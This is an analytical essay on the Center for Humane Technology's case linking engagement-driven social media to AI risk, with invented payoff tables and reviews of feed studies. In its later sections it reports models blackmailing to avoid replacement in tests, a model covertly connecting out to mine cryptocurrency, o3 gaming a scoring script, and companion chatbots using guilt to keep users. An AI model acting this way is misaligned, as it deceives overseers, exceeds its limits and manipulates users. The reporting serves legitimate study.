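# From the attention economy to AI risk: the Center for Humane Technology's argument

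## What Time Well Spent argued and how the argument moved to AI

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design and release their products. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018, building on an earlier campaign called Time Well Spent. It became widely known for its criticism of social media, mainly through the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), and has applied the same criticism to artificial intelligence since 2023. CHT argues that the way a company makes money predicts the harm its product will do, and that competition stops any company from behaving better on its own.

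CHT's founders developed this claim in the context of the attention economy, the markets in which companies earn money from their users' time and attention, mostly through advertising.

### The argument about attention

In 2013 Harris, then at Google, sent about ten colleagues a slide deck titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention", and it spread through the company. The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the text in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris wrote that a handful of designers at three companies were shaping how millions of people spend their attention, and he listed the human weaknesses that products exploit. People underestimate how long a quick look will take. Unpredictable rewards keep them checking, as slot machines do. They fear missing something, act on impulse when nothing slows them down, and choose badly under stress. Near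 the end, Harris moved from design to economics, arguing that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so their makers cannot stop without giving up growth. He called this an arms race and a tragedy of the commons.

The next year he introduced Time Well Spent, a campaign he had devised with James Williams and Joe Edelman. It targeted the metric that companies were maximizing, which was the time users spent on their products. In *An ethical attention economy*, Harris (2015) proposed a certificate, similar to an organic food label, that would rate products by "time well spent" instead.

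Harris gave a full version of the reasoning in a Stanford lecture, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017). It starts with who pays for the technology. Harris's own startup, Apture, made a tool that let readers look things up without leaving a web page, and he wanted it to help people learn. But its customer was *The Economist*, and Apture had to show that readers were spending longer on the magazine's website. Harris saw Facebook, YouTube and Twitter in the same position on a far larger scale, with stock prices that depend on how much attention they capture. CHT calls this misaligned incentives, meaning that a company profits from something other than what is good for its users or society. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and Harris said the people he knew at these companies meant well.

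When revenue rises with use, managers judge a design by clicks, replies or minutes spent. Engagement optimization means choosing content or design to raise those numbers. Its defenders can answer that a click shows what a person wanted. Harris replied that people also click on things that upset or outrage them. This reply is important to his argument because if clicks did track what people want, engagement would be a fair measure of benefit, and companies' incentives would be aligned with users' interests.

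Competition then selects the designs that hold people best. Harris's example was the follower count, which Instagram took over from Twitter. Its designers could think of it as helping users see who shared their interests. It also gave everyone a reason to log in daily and check the number, so it survived. Rivals had to target something stronger, first people's habits, then their friendships, then their sense of worth. Harris called this the "race to the bottom of the brain stem", a phrase he had already used on PBS in January 2017. When a student asked how anyone could persuade Snapchat to drop "streaks", which count the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages, Harris answered that nobody could, so long as Snapchat's business was to maximize attention.

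The lecture supports its claims about incentives better than its claims about effects. Harris suggested that people had come to value fame much more highly because of follower counts, but his only evidence was the timing. An incentive to capture attention can be real even if the damage it causes is smaller than he supposed, or different.

### The race as a payoff table

The numbers in this table are invented. Two app companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or maximize engagement. Each cell gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

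| | B holds back | B maximizes engagement |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 13 |
| A maximizes engagement | A 13, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 10 by also holding back and 13 by maximizing. If B maximizes, A earns 2 by holding back and 6 by maximizing. A therefore does better by maximizing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both maximize and earn 6 each, although both would prefer 10. This is a race dynamic, in which each competitor does something they would all prefer nobody did, because holding back alone means losing. A mutual promise to hold back does not help, since either company still gains 3 by breaking it.

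A binding rule does help. If a regulator fines each company 5 for compulsive design, maximizing brings in 8 instead of 13 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 6 against an unrestrained one. Each company then earns more by holding back, whatever its rival does. With a fine of 3.5, a company would hold back only if it trusted its rival to do the same. The fine must be above 4 to make that trust unnecessary.

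Changing a product's source of revenue can weaken the incentive to capture users' time without regulation. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the company earns nothing from extra minutes. Harris therefore recommended products that people pay for directly. He also conceded that even a meditation app needs its users' attention and has to form a habit in them. A subscriber who never opens an app will eventually cancel, so some incentive to capture time remains.

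Harris's other remedy was to "go up a level" and turn to the companies that make phones and operating systems. Apple earns its money from devices, so it can afford to change the notifications and home screens through which apps compete. In 2018 Google and Apple released tools that let people see and limit their screen time, and Mark Zuckerberg announced that he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". None of this changed what advertisers were paying for, so the payoffs in the table hardly changed.

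The table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the companies themselves do worse when all of them maximize. Harris told his Stanford audience that advertising was "super profitable", and asked who would want regulation while Facebook's stock was soaring. If he is right, the bottom right cell might hold 12 each rather than 6. The companies would then be content with the race, and the harm would fall on users, who do not appear in the table, which economists call an externality. A rule could still fix this, but the fine would now have to exceed 10, and the companies would fight the rule instead of welcoming it as a way out of a shared trap. CHT's talk of companies "caught" in a race fits the original numbers, but much of what Harris says about social media fits the altered ones.

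### "The AI Dilemma"

On March 9, 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". According to CHT's page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the AI industry had approached them with concerns. Harris gave more detail on the podcast *Making Sense* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said that friends who had moved to AI laboratories called him in January 2023 and told him that a large jump in capabilities was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the arms race between the companies was out of control. He first asked whether a thousand people weren't already working on AI safety. They were, but he concluded that their policy papers were not turning into action.

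Harris and Raskin built the talk on three rules of technology. First, whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities, as mass-produced cameras led to a legal right to privacy. Second, if the technology confers power, it starts a race. Third, if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. These rules generalize the attention argument by replacing advertising revenue with power. This lets the argument cover AI as well as apps but makes it less precise, because anyone can find out who pays Facebook and for what, while power is much harder to measure. Harris and Raskin did not think tragedy was certain. They pointed to nuclear weapons, which treaties and institutions had helped to confine to nine countries.

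The Center for Humane Technology called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. It described the software that ranks a feed as a simple AI that predicts what will keep someone scrolling, and blamed it for addiction, polarization, false news and other harms. (Whether such a feed counts as misaligned AI is a separate question.) It called generative models, which produce text, images and sound, the "second contact", and warned that they would bring automated hacking, scams that clone a voice from three seconds of audio, propaganda tailored to each reader, and a "race to intimacy" among chatbots.

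Harris argued that social media had become hard to regulate because children's social lives, journalism, elections and national security had all come to depend on it. People who depend on a product will resist its removal, even if they dislike it. He wanted society to act on generative AI before it became similarly entangled. This advice is reasonable, but it means acting when there is the least evidence about the technology's harms, because few people are using it yet.

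Harris said ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. Microsoft was putting a chatbot into the Windows taskbar. Snapchat had added one to its app, which many teenagers used, because, according to Harris, it would otherwise lose to a competitor that did. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old about to go on a trip with a much older man, and its replies encouraged the plan. The exchange shows that Snapchat had released the chatbot to minors without catching an obvious danger, though a single conversation cannot show how often the chatbot failed.

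Their proposals were modest compared with their warnings. They wanted AI companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, though Harris said this was "not about stopping the research". They also wanted makers to have to show that a model was safe, as drug and aircraft makers do with their products. Raskin also relayed proposals that a company should know who its customers are before giving them access to a model, and should pay for the damage if the model leaks.

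### Laboratories in place of app companies

The same payoff table, with the same numbers, applies to two AI laboratories if "holding back" means another year of testing before release. A laboratory that waits while its rival releases loses users, investors and staff, so both release early. Snapchat's chatbot is a fair example of an early release. A binding rule still changes the outcome.

AI laboratories, however, compete over capability as well as users, and Harris and Raskin stressed that AI can be used to make stronger AI. A laboratory's lead may therefore grow, whereas an app that falls behind can copy a rival's feature within months. In the table, this widens the gap between 13 and 2, so the fine has to grow too. The talk's request also has a weakness, because a rule that delays only public release leaves laboratories free to race in private.

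Changing the revenue source is a much weaker remedy for AI, because AI laboratories already earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers. By the 2017 test of who pays whom, they ought to behave better than Facebook. On *Making Sense*, Harris argued that neither subscriptions of $20 a month nor advertising could ever repay what the companies have borrowed and raised, and that only replacing human labor, a market he put at $50 trillion, would do so. The Singju Post's transcript contains no figures for the companies' debts or revenues, so his argument is best read as an inference about what investors expect. If it is right, the misalignment has shifted from users to workers. A firm that buys software to replace its clerks gets what it pays for, and the harm falls on the clerks, who are not the customer.

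States also compete, and no higher authority can fine them. This leads to the most common objection to CHT, that China will win if American companies slow down.

CHT has responded in different ways to the concern that slowing AI deployment would let China overtake the United States. In 2023 Harris and Raskin said that reckless deployment was itself a way of losing, because social media had already left American society incoherent. They said the Chinese government distrusted language models it could not control and was keeping them from its public. They also said China tended to follow American work closely, so fewer public releases would slow it down too, and gave the example of Facebook's new model, which leaked onto the internet within days of release. Export controls on advanced technology, they said, would preserve the American lead while research went on.

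Part of that answer is now out of date. By April 2026 Harris was naming the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, among those in the race. He now relied on a different argument, that there is no benefit in being first to build something nobody can control. He said China's rulers value control above everything, so self-interest alone should bring them to an agreement, and he cited the Indus Waters Treaty as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on survival. The treaty is a weaker precedent than he suggested, because India and Pakistan signed it between wars, in 1960, and India suspended its participation in 2025. CHT's policy director, Camille Carlton, makes a narrower reply in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Most of the bills before American state legislatures concern things like chatbots, and Carlton doubts that chatbots help anyone beat China. That seems right,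 but it doesn't answer the objection to stricter rules.

### From deployment harms to takeover

In "The AI Dilemma", Harris told the audience that the talk was not about "the AGI apocalypse" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Raskin explained that this meant AI becoming smarter than humans across the board, starting to improve itself, and carrying out some instruction with disastrous results. He called this a real concern, and the talk quoted a survey of researchers about extinction, so the two were postponing the subject rather than dismissing it. Harris had once been much more doubtful. Around 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that had taken up AI risk early, and was frustrated that they were worrying about a hypothetical AI while social media was, as he saw it, already running out of control. He has since said that he was "really wrong".

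By 2026 the postponed subject was central to the argument. In April Harris described tests in which leading models, facing replacement in a simulated company, resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs. He also described a case at Alibaba in which a model in training opened a hidden connection to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency. The Alibaba case supports his argument better, because researchers had constructed the blackmail scenario. Harris mentioned that Anthropic had since trained away most of the blackmail, and added that newer models more often recognize when someone is testing them.

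In September, TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026) reported Harris's warning about some 1,200 AI agents that had organized themselves on their own message board. He took this as evidence that AI was already going rogue, and urged people to press lawmakers to slow the most advanced systems. Agents that organize themselves are harder to oversee, but that alone falls short of a bid for power. In November, ChinaTechNews.com's *We're At The 'Uncontrollability Point'* (2026) reported Harris as saying that people at the laboratories expected AI to take over its own development within three to twelve months. Harris was relaying what unnamed insiders believe, and he is unusually well placed to hear it.

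The incentive argument explains why companies racing each other release chatbots too early, but not why an AI would work against the people who built it. To explain that, Harris needs a further premise, taken from AI safety research, that a capable system may seek power and resources whatever its goal is, because they make almost any goal easier to reach. Competition increases the danger by leaving less time to find and fix the problem. Someone can accept everything CHT says about business models and still reject the premise about power, or the reverse.

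It also changes the payoff table. Harris told Democracy Now! in *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race shifts once each side fears a shared defeat more than it fears losing to its rival. To see how far this holds with the invented numbers, let *p* be the chance that racing, by one laboratory or both, ends in a loss of control that gives each a payoff of −100. If B holds back, A can expect 13(1 − *p*) − 100*p* from racing and a certain 10 from restraint. Restraint is then better for A if *p* exceeds 3/113, or about 3 percent.

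Suppose that B is racing anyway. A faces the danger either way, so it compares 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for holding back with 6(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for joining in. Racing has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p* below 1, unless a second racer makes the danger markedly worse. So fear is enough to restrain a laboratory only if it expects its rival to hold back. Harris described much the same trap on *Making Sense*, saying that leaders who think the outcome is inevitable feel no guilt about racing, and that some would rather the AI that replaces humanity were their own. This is why he puts so much weight on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the danger and knows that everyone else knows it. Common knowledge might change what each side expects of the other, but either side could still cheat, so a treaty would need some means of detecting cheating.

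### The AI Roadmap

CHT published its list of remedies, *The AI Roadmap*, in spring 2026. It pairs seven principles with proposed changes in social norms, laws and product design.

| Principle | What CHT wants |
|---|---|
| Safe and transparent development | Independent testing before release, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| A duty of care to the public | Product liability for AI companies |
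| Design for human well-being | Chatbots that do not imitate people, with extra protection for minors |
| Meaningful work and dignity | Taxes that favor employing people over automation, with AI companies helping to pay for the transition |
| Rights and freedom | People's control over their own data and likeness |
| International limits | Cooperation between states to calm the race and keep AI under human control |
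| Balanced power | A public say in how companies build AI and governments regulate it |

Liability is the most important of CHT's policy proposals. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at CHT, called clear accountability the foundation for much of the rest, and pointed to the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley that would define AI as a product. CHT also opposes legal personhood for AI, because a company could then shift the blame onto its chatbot. Liability serves as the fine in the payoff table, and it doesn't require legislators to foresee each bad design. It suits harms that a court can trace to a product and that a company can afford to pay for, but a loss of control on the scale Harris now fears would meet neither condition.

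The principle on international limits addresses that danger, but the Center for Humane Technology's summary calls only for collaboration and adequate safeguards, without naming an inspector or a penalty. Harris has been more specific in interviews. He wants governments to outlaw closed-loop self-improvement, in which an AI runs experiments and rewrites itself with no human involved, and to jail those who attempt it. That would limit research, which the 2023 talk had promised to leave alone. He said on *Making Sense* that the Roadmap's domestic measures were "much smaller" than the problems he had been describing.

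## Engagement-ranked feeds as an example of misaligned AI

In "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin argued that the world had already experienced misaligned AI through social media. Engineers told a fairly simple system to maximize engagement, and it harmed society, although nobody intended that. Harris said that even a "relatively small misalignment" had been enough to cause this harm, and that nobody had fixed it since. He made the argument just as strongly in April 2026, when, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he called the feed a "baby AI" and blamed it for the most anxious and depressed generation in our lifetimes and for pushing political parties much further apart.

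If he is right, billions of people have lived with a mild form of misalignment for years, so it is no longer a speculative danger.

### How a feed ranks posts

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day but each user reads only a few hundred, so the platform has to choose which ones to show. It removes clearly illegal posts and gathers a set of candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. Its recommender system then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The system multiplies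 each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Engineers use data on what the user does next to retrain the system.

X (formerly Twitter) counts a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of liking a friend's photograph and no chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photograph scores 0.30. A provocative post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37, so it appears above the photograph. People at the company choose the weights, while the software learns the probabilities from data.

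Here is an invented feed with room for two posts. The ratings are what the user would say the next day, out of ten.

| Post | Predicted minutes | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Political shouting match | 6 | 3 |
| Celebrity feud | 5 | 4 |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 3 | 8 |
| A friend's new job | 2 | 9 |

Ranking by minutes picks the shouting match and the feud, which hold the user for 11 minutes and earn an average rating of 3.5. Ranking by later rating picks the tap and the friend's news, which hold the user for 5 minutes and earn an average of 8.5. A company could compromise by counting each rating point as extra viewing time. If a point counts for less than 30 seconds, the feed does not change. Above 30 seconds, the tap replaces the feud, and above 40 seconds, the friend's news also replaces the shouting match. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it considers users' opinions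 and still show them the same posts as before.

### When the target leaves something out

Minutes are a proxy objective that fails here because it omits something the user values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission does harm. In their model, a person values *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. Because resources are limited, it can eventually get more of one feature only by giving up another.

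In one of their examples, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer leaves them out of the objective. The figures below are invented to fit this setup, on the assumption that none of the four can fall below zero.

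| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (revenue + quality) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, then erases the gain, and finally leaves everyone worse off than at the start. The last step raises the proxy by 1 percent and lowers total value by nearly 12 percent. A company that tracked only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

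Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each good matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one of the omitted goods must be able to fall very far. The loss in the table is small because nothing can drop below zero. The theorem concerns the long run, so a real feed might still be in the second row of the table, where ranking has helped its users, and only evidence can show which row it is in.

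The mathematics also suggests remedies. One is to stop optimizing early, before the loss occurs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several authors who discuss limiting how hard a system optimizes. Another is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this brings steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing, if the proxy always covers what people currently care about most, and if the machine changes the world no faster than people can react. Platforms do some of this. According to Milli and colleagues, many ask users how interested they are in a post and use predictions of the answers in the ranking, although engagement still dominates. So Harris overstates the case when he says that nothing has been fixed. His better point is that a company whose revenue depends on how long people stay has little reason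 to revise a proxy that measures time spent.

A proxy that is only slightly wrong can also fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an agent that passes through an intermediate stage on its way to a goal with reward *M*. The proxy mistakenly adds a reward of *M*/20 for being at the intermediate stage. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long period with little reward, so its best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate stage forever, collecting the small reward. Opening an app is similarly a means to something else, such as hearing from a friend. The paper's example is constructed and does not show how often real proxies fail this badly, but it lends some support to Harris's idea that a small misalignment can be enough to cause a serious failure.

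### What people see

The audit by Milli and colleagues is the best direct test of whether engagement ranking serves users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

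When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, however, people rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Only its political tweets were rated lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. This supports Harris's point that clicks are a poor guide to what people want, but mainly for politics. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

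The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. The share of tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same. A feed can thus give users what they ask for and still be bad for society, which makes CHT's standard of "good for its users or society" harder to meet than it sounds.

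Epstein and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in people's values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition. They studied 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. The accounts people followed tended to post things that matched their values (average correlation 0.30), while the posts X's algorithm favored tended slightly to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and X treats the reply as a strong sign of interest and shows them more posts like it. This is a plausible explanation of how a feed could come to conflict with its users' values without anyone planning it. But the researchers could classify only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from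 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

### What people come to think

Changing what people see does not necessarily change their minds. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so the engagement ranking had been reducing users' exposure to some bad material. Political polarization and knowledge did not measurably change.

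A companion experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut the amount of content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent. It too found no measurable effect on the outcomes registered in advance.

These results count against the simplest version of CHT's argument, in which the ranking makes people hate each other and turning it off would calm them down. They are weaker evidence against the rest of it. Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the study, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. More importantly, changing a few thousand people's feeds does not change what politicians and newspapers produce. Harris claims that engagement ranking changed the incentives of the whole media, so everyone now writes for the algorithm. If so, a chronological feed is full of the same material, and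 no experiment of this kind would detect the harm.

Researchers have since run experiments on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week, after three days of normal use. A language model identified political posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. Moving those posts far down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that either effect equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. Adding the posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but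 this effect had gone by the final survey.

That experiment tested a kind of content, and it cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, a much stronger intervention than turning off a ranking algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the algorithm itself in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching feeds in either direction did not change how people felt about the opposing party or how satisfied they were with life. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological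 one had no such effect on political views.

This asymmetry may explain the null results from Facebook. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Most people in the Facebook study had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so any effect of this kind would already have occurred. Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed in the first place differ from those who don't.

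It is also unclear how much of the shift CHT can attribute to engagement. X's algorithm favored posts with far more likes and comments, as expected, but it also favored conservative posts and showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these depend on a platform owner's preferences. An earlier study found that the algorithm already tilted right before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

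The experiments support a smaller claim than Harris's. Engagement ranking on Twitter made political content angrier, and a feed can shift some opinions within weeks. None of the experiments shows that ranking made the parties more polarized. They also don't test his claim about an epidemic of anxiety among teenagers, because they studied adults on X.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell went further than Harris. He argued that a system built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by catering to their existing tastes. It is easier to predict what people with consistent tastes will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. On this account, the feed radicalizes people because that gets more clicks.

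Software trained only to predict a user's next response isn't rewarded for what the user clicks next month, so its training wouldn't push it to behave this way. The effect requires some form of long-run optimization. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In 2022, Russell, Micah Carroll and two colleagues used simulated users to study how a recommender trained that way can shift people's preferences. A platform's own testing could have the same effect. Platforms compare versions of their ranking software and keep the ones that bring users back, so they might select a version that reshaped people's habits without any engineer knowing why it performed better.

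The evidence from real users supports only part of the claim. Gauthier and colleagues showed that an algorithm can change whom people follow, and that the change lasts after the algorithm is switched off, but they didn't measure whether those people became more predictable. Harris told his 2023 audience that YouTube's recommendations had sent people down "rabbit holes", but Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites. Russell's mechanism is possible, but nobody has shown it operating on a major platform.

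### Whose goal is misaligned?

Even if feeds did all the harm that Harris attributes to them, they might still be a poor example of misaligned AI, because a feed works as its owner intended. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on Facebook, and they did. The fault would lie in the company's goal, and better engineering would have increased the harm.

AI safety researchers worry about a different failure, in which developers choose a goal and the system ends up with another one. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means giving a system an objective that captures what people really want. Inner alignment means getting the system to behave in line with the objective it was given. A feed is at most a failure of outer alignment, and whether it is one depends on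 whose wishes count. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who set the objective is worse off, whereas an engagement-ranked feed usually makes that person rich at the expense of others.

Feeds also lack the abilities that make misaligned AI frightening. A ranking algorithm scores a list of posts and stops. It does not make plans, and it cannot detect that someone is about to turn it off. Meta took thousands of people off its ranked feeds for a study, and in 2023 X let anyone leave its ranked feed by clicking a different tab. Feeds therefore provide very little evidence about whether people could regain control of a system that was trying to keep control.

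Harris himself distinguished the two cases in 2023, when he said that the new generative models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". He worried about their capabilities and the speed at which companies were releasing them. Those dangers don't require a bad objective, since a criminal can use an obedient model to run a scam. The history of engagement ranking is good evidence that companies release products before they understand the effects, but it has no particular bearing on whether language models will help people write malware. The comparison works much better for chatbots that companies train on users' approval.

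CHT's best reply is that it hardly matters why a harmful system stays on. If competition prevents every company from switching it off, the public is no better off than if the machine had resisted shutdown. The Facebook experiment gives this reply some support. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent only 37 percent more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the ranked group. A company that gave up ranking on its own would lose much of that time to its rivals.

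Some improvements are less expensive, however. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed, they found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might have detected a small change. If companies can remove some of the worst material at almost no cost, competition is a poor excuse for leaving it in. The remedy also depends on why a system is hard to change. A binding rule can help when competition keeps companies from changing a system, but it is useless when the owner cannot control the system.

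The comparison is strongest where current models learn to game their scores. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that it had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted it. As with a feed, the system optimized a number that stood in for what people wanted. But in this case the developer did not get what it wanted either. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to want a model that really speeds up programs, so fixing the company's incentives would not have prevented the cheating.

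## The "race to intimacy" in chatbots and AI companions

In March 2023 Harris and Raskin predicted that AI companies would soon compete for intimacy with their users, not just for their attention. Raskin said the winner would be whichever chatbot held the "primary intimate relationship" in someone's life. Harris's example was Replika, an app that gives each user a chatbot as a friend. Raskin also imagined "AlphaPersuade", a system that would learn persuasion by practicing against itself, much as AlphaGo had mastered the board game Go. He expected companies to use it in this race.

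Raskin posed as a 13-year-old in a conversation with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and read screenshots of it to the audience. My AI appeared at the top of a user's list of friends, and Harris pointed out that it would still answer after a child's real friends had gone to bed. When Raskin, as the child, mentioned having sex with the older man, My AI gave advice instead of a warning. The exchange is better evidence of a missing safeguard than of a race to intimacy, because none of the replies encouraged the child to become more attached to the chatbot. The two problems are linked, though, because a chatbot that goes along with whatever users say is pleasant to talk to but dangerous for someone in trouble.

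### From attention to attachment

The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) placed the prediction within a broader theory. It describes an "attachment economy" that makes money from people's capacity to bond, as the attention economy did from their focus. Much of the theory comes from the researcher Zak Stein, whose views are set out in the center's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*. Attachment is the system through which infants bond with their caregivers, and Stein argues that it later shapes their friendships and their sense of who they are. He worries more about a mild, common condition in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines than about the more severe and rarer "AI psychosis", the publicized cases in which users lose touch with reality. Children have long had teddy bears, but a teddy bear doesn't try to convince a child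 that it is real, and Stein says a healthy child still prefers the parent.

Researchers could measure the preference Stein describes, but he gives no estimate of how common it is. His research coalition collects stories from people who believe AI has harmed them. These accounts can show what the harm looks like, but not how often it happens. His explanation of psychosis is more speculative. He suggests that spending hours trying to read the feelings of a chatbot, which has none, disrupts the brain's "mirror neurons" and the person's grip on reality. Neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people.

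CHT also overstates how much of AI use is companionship. Daniel Barcay, its executive director, wrote in 2025 that companionship had become the top use of generative AI. That ranking came from an analysis of online posts, and people who post about their chatbots are unlikely to be typical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified actual messages and found that only 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. Companionship is more common among young people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media estimate that 52 percent of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

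### Why people come back

Memory lets a user pick up yesterday's conversation without explaining everything again. A persona, with a name and a consistent personality, makes the chatbot seem like someone to return to. Flattery makes each visit pleasant, and a chatbot, unlike a human friend, is available at every hour. The Center for Humane Technology's *What's at Stake* (2026) adds to these features the follow-up questions and offers that chatbots use to prolong a conversation.

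Return visits can then influence how a company changes its chatbot. The company can compare two versions and keep the one people use more, or train the next model on users' ratings or conversations. It can do this without wanting users to become dependent. Features that bring people back also have innocent uses. Memory, for example, helps a programmer who is halfway through a project.

The incentive is clearest in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose product is attachment. MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* puts Character.AI's audience at 20 million people a month. Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*.

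*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could delay the user, such as guilt or a hint at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The experiments show an effect on behavior within one conversation, but they do not establish intent, because a model could have picked up these tactics from fiction or from training on engagement. One of the six apps never used the tactics, so they are avoidable.

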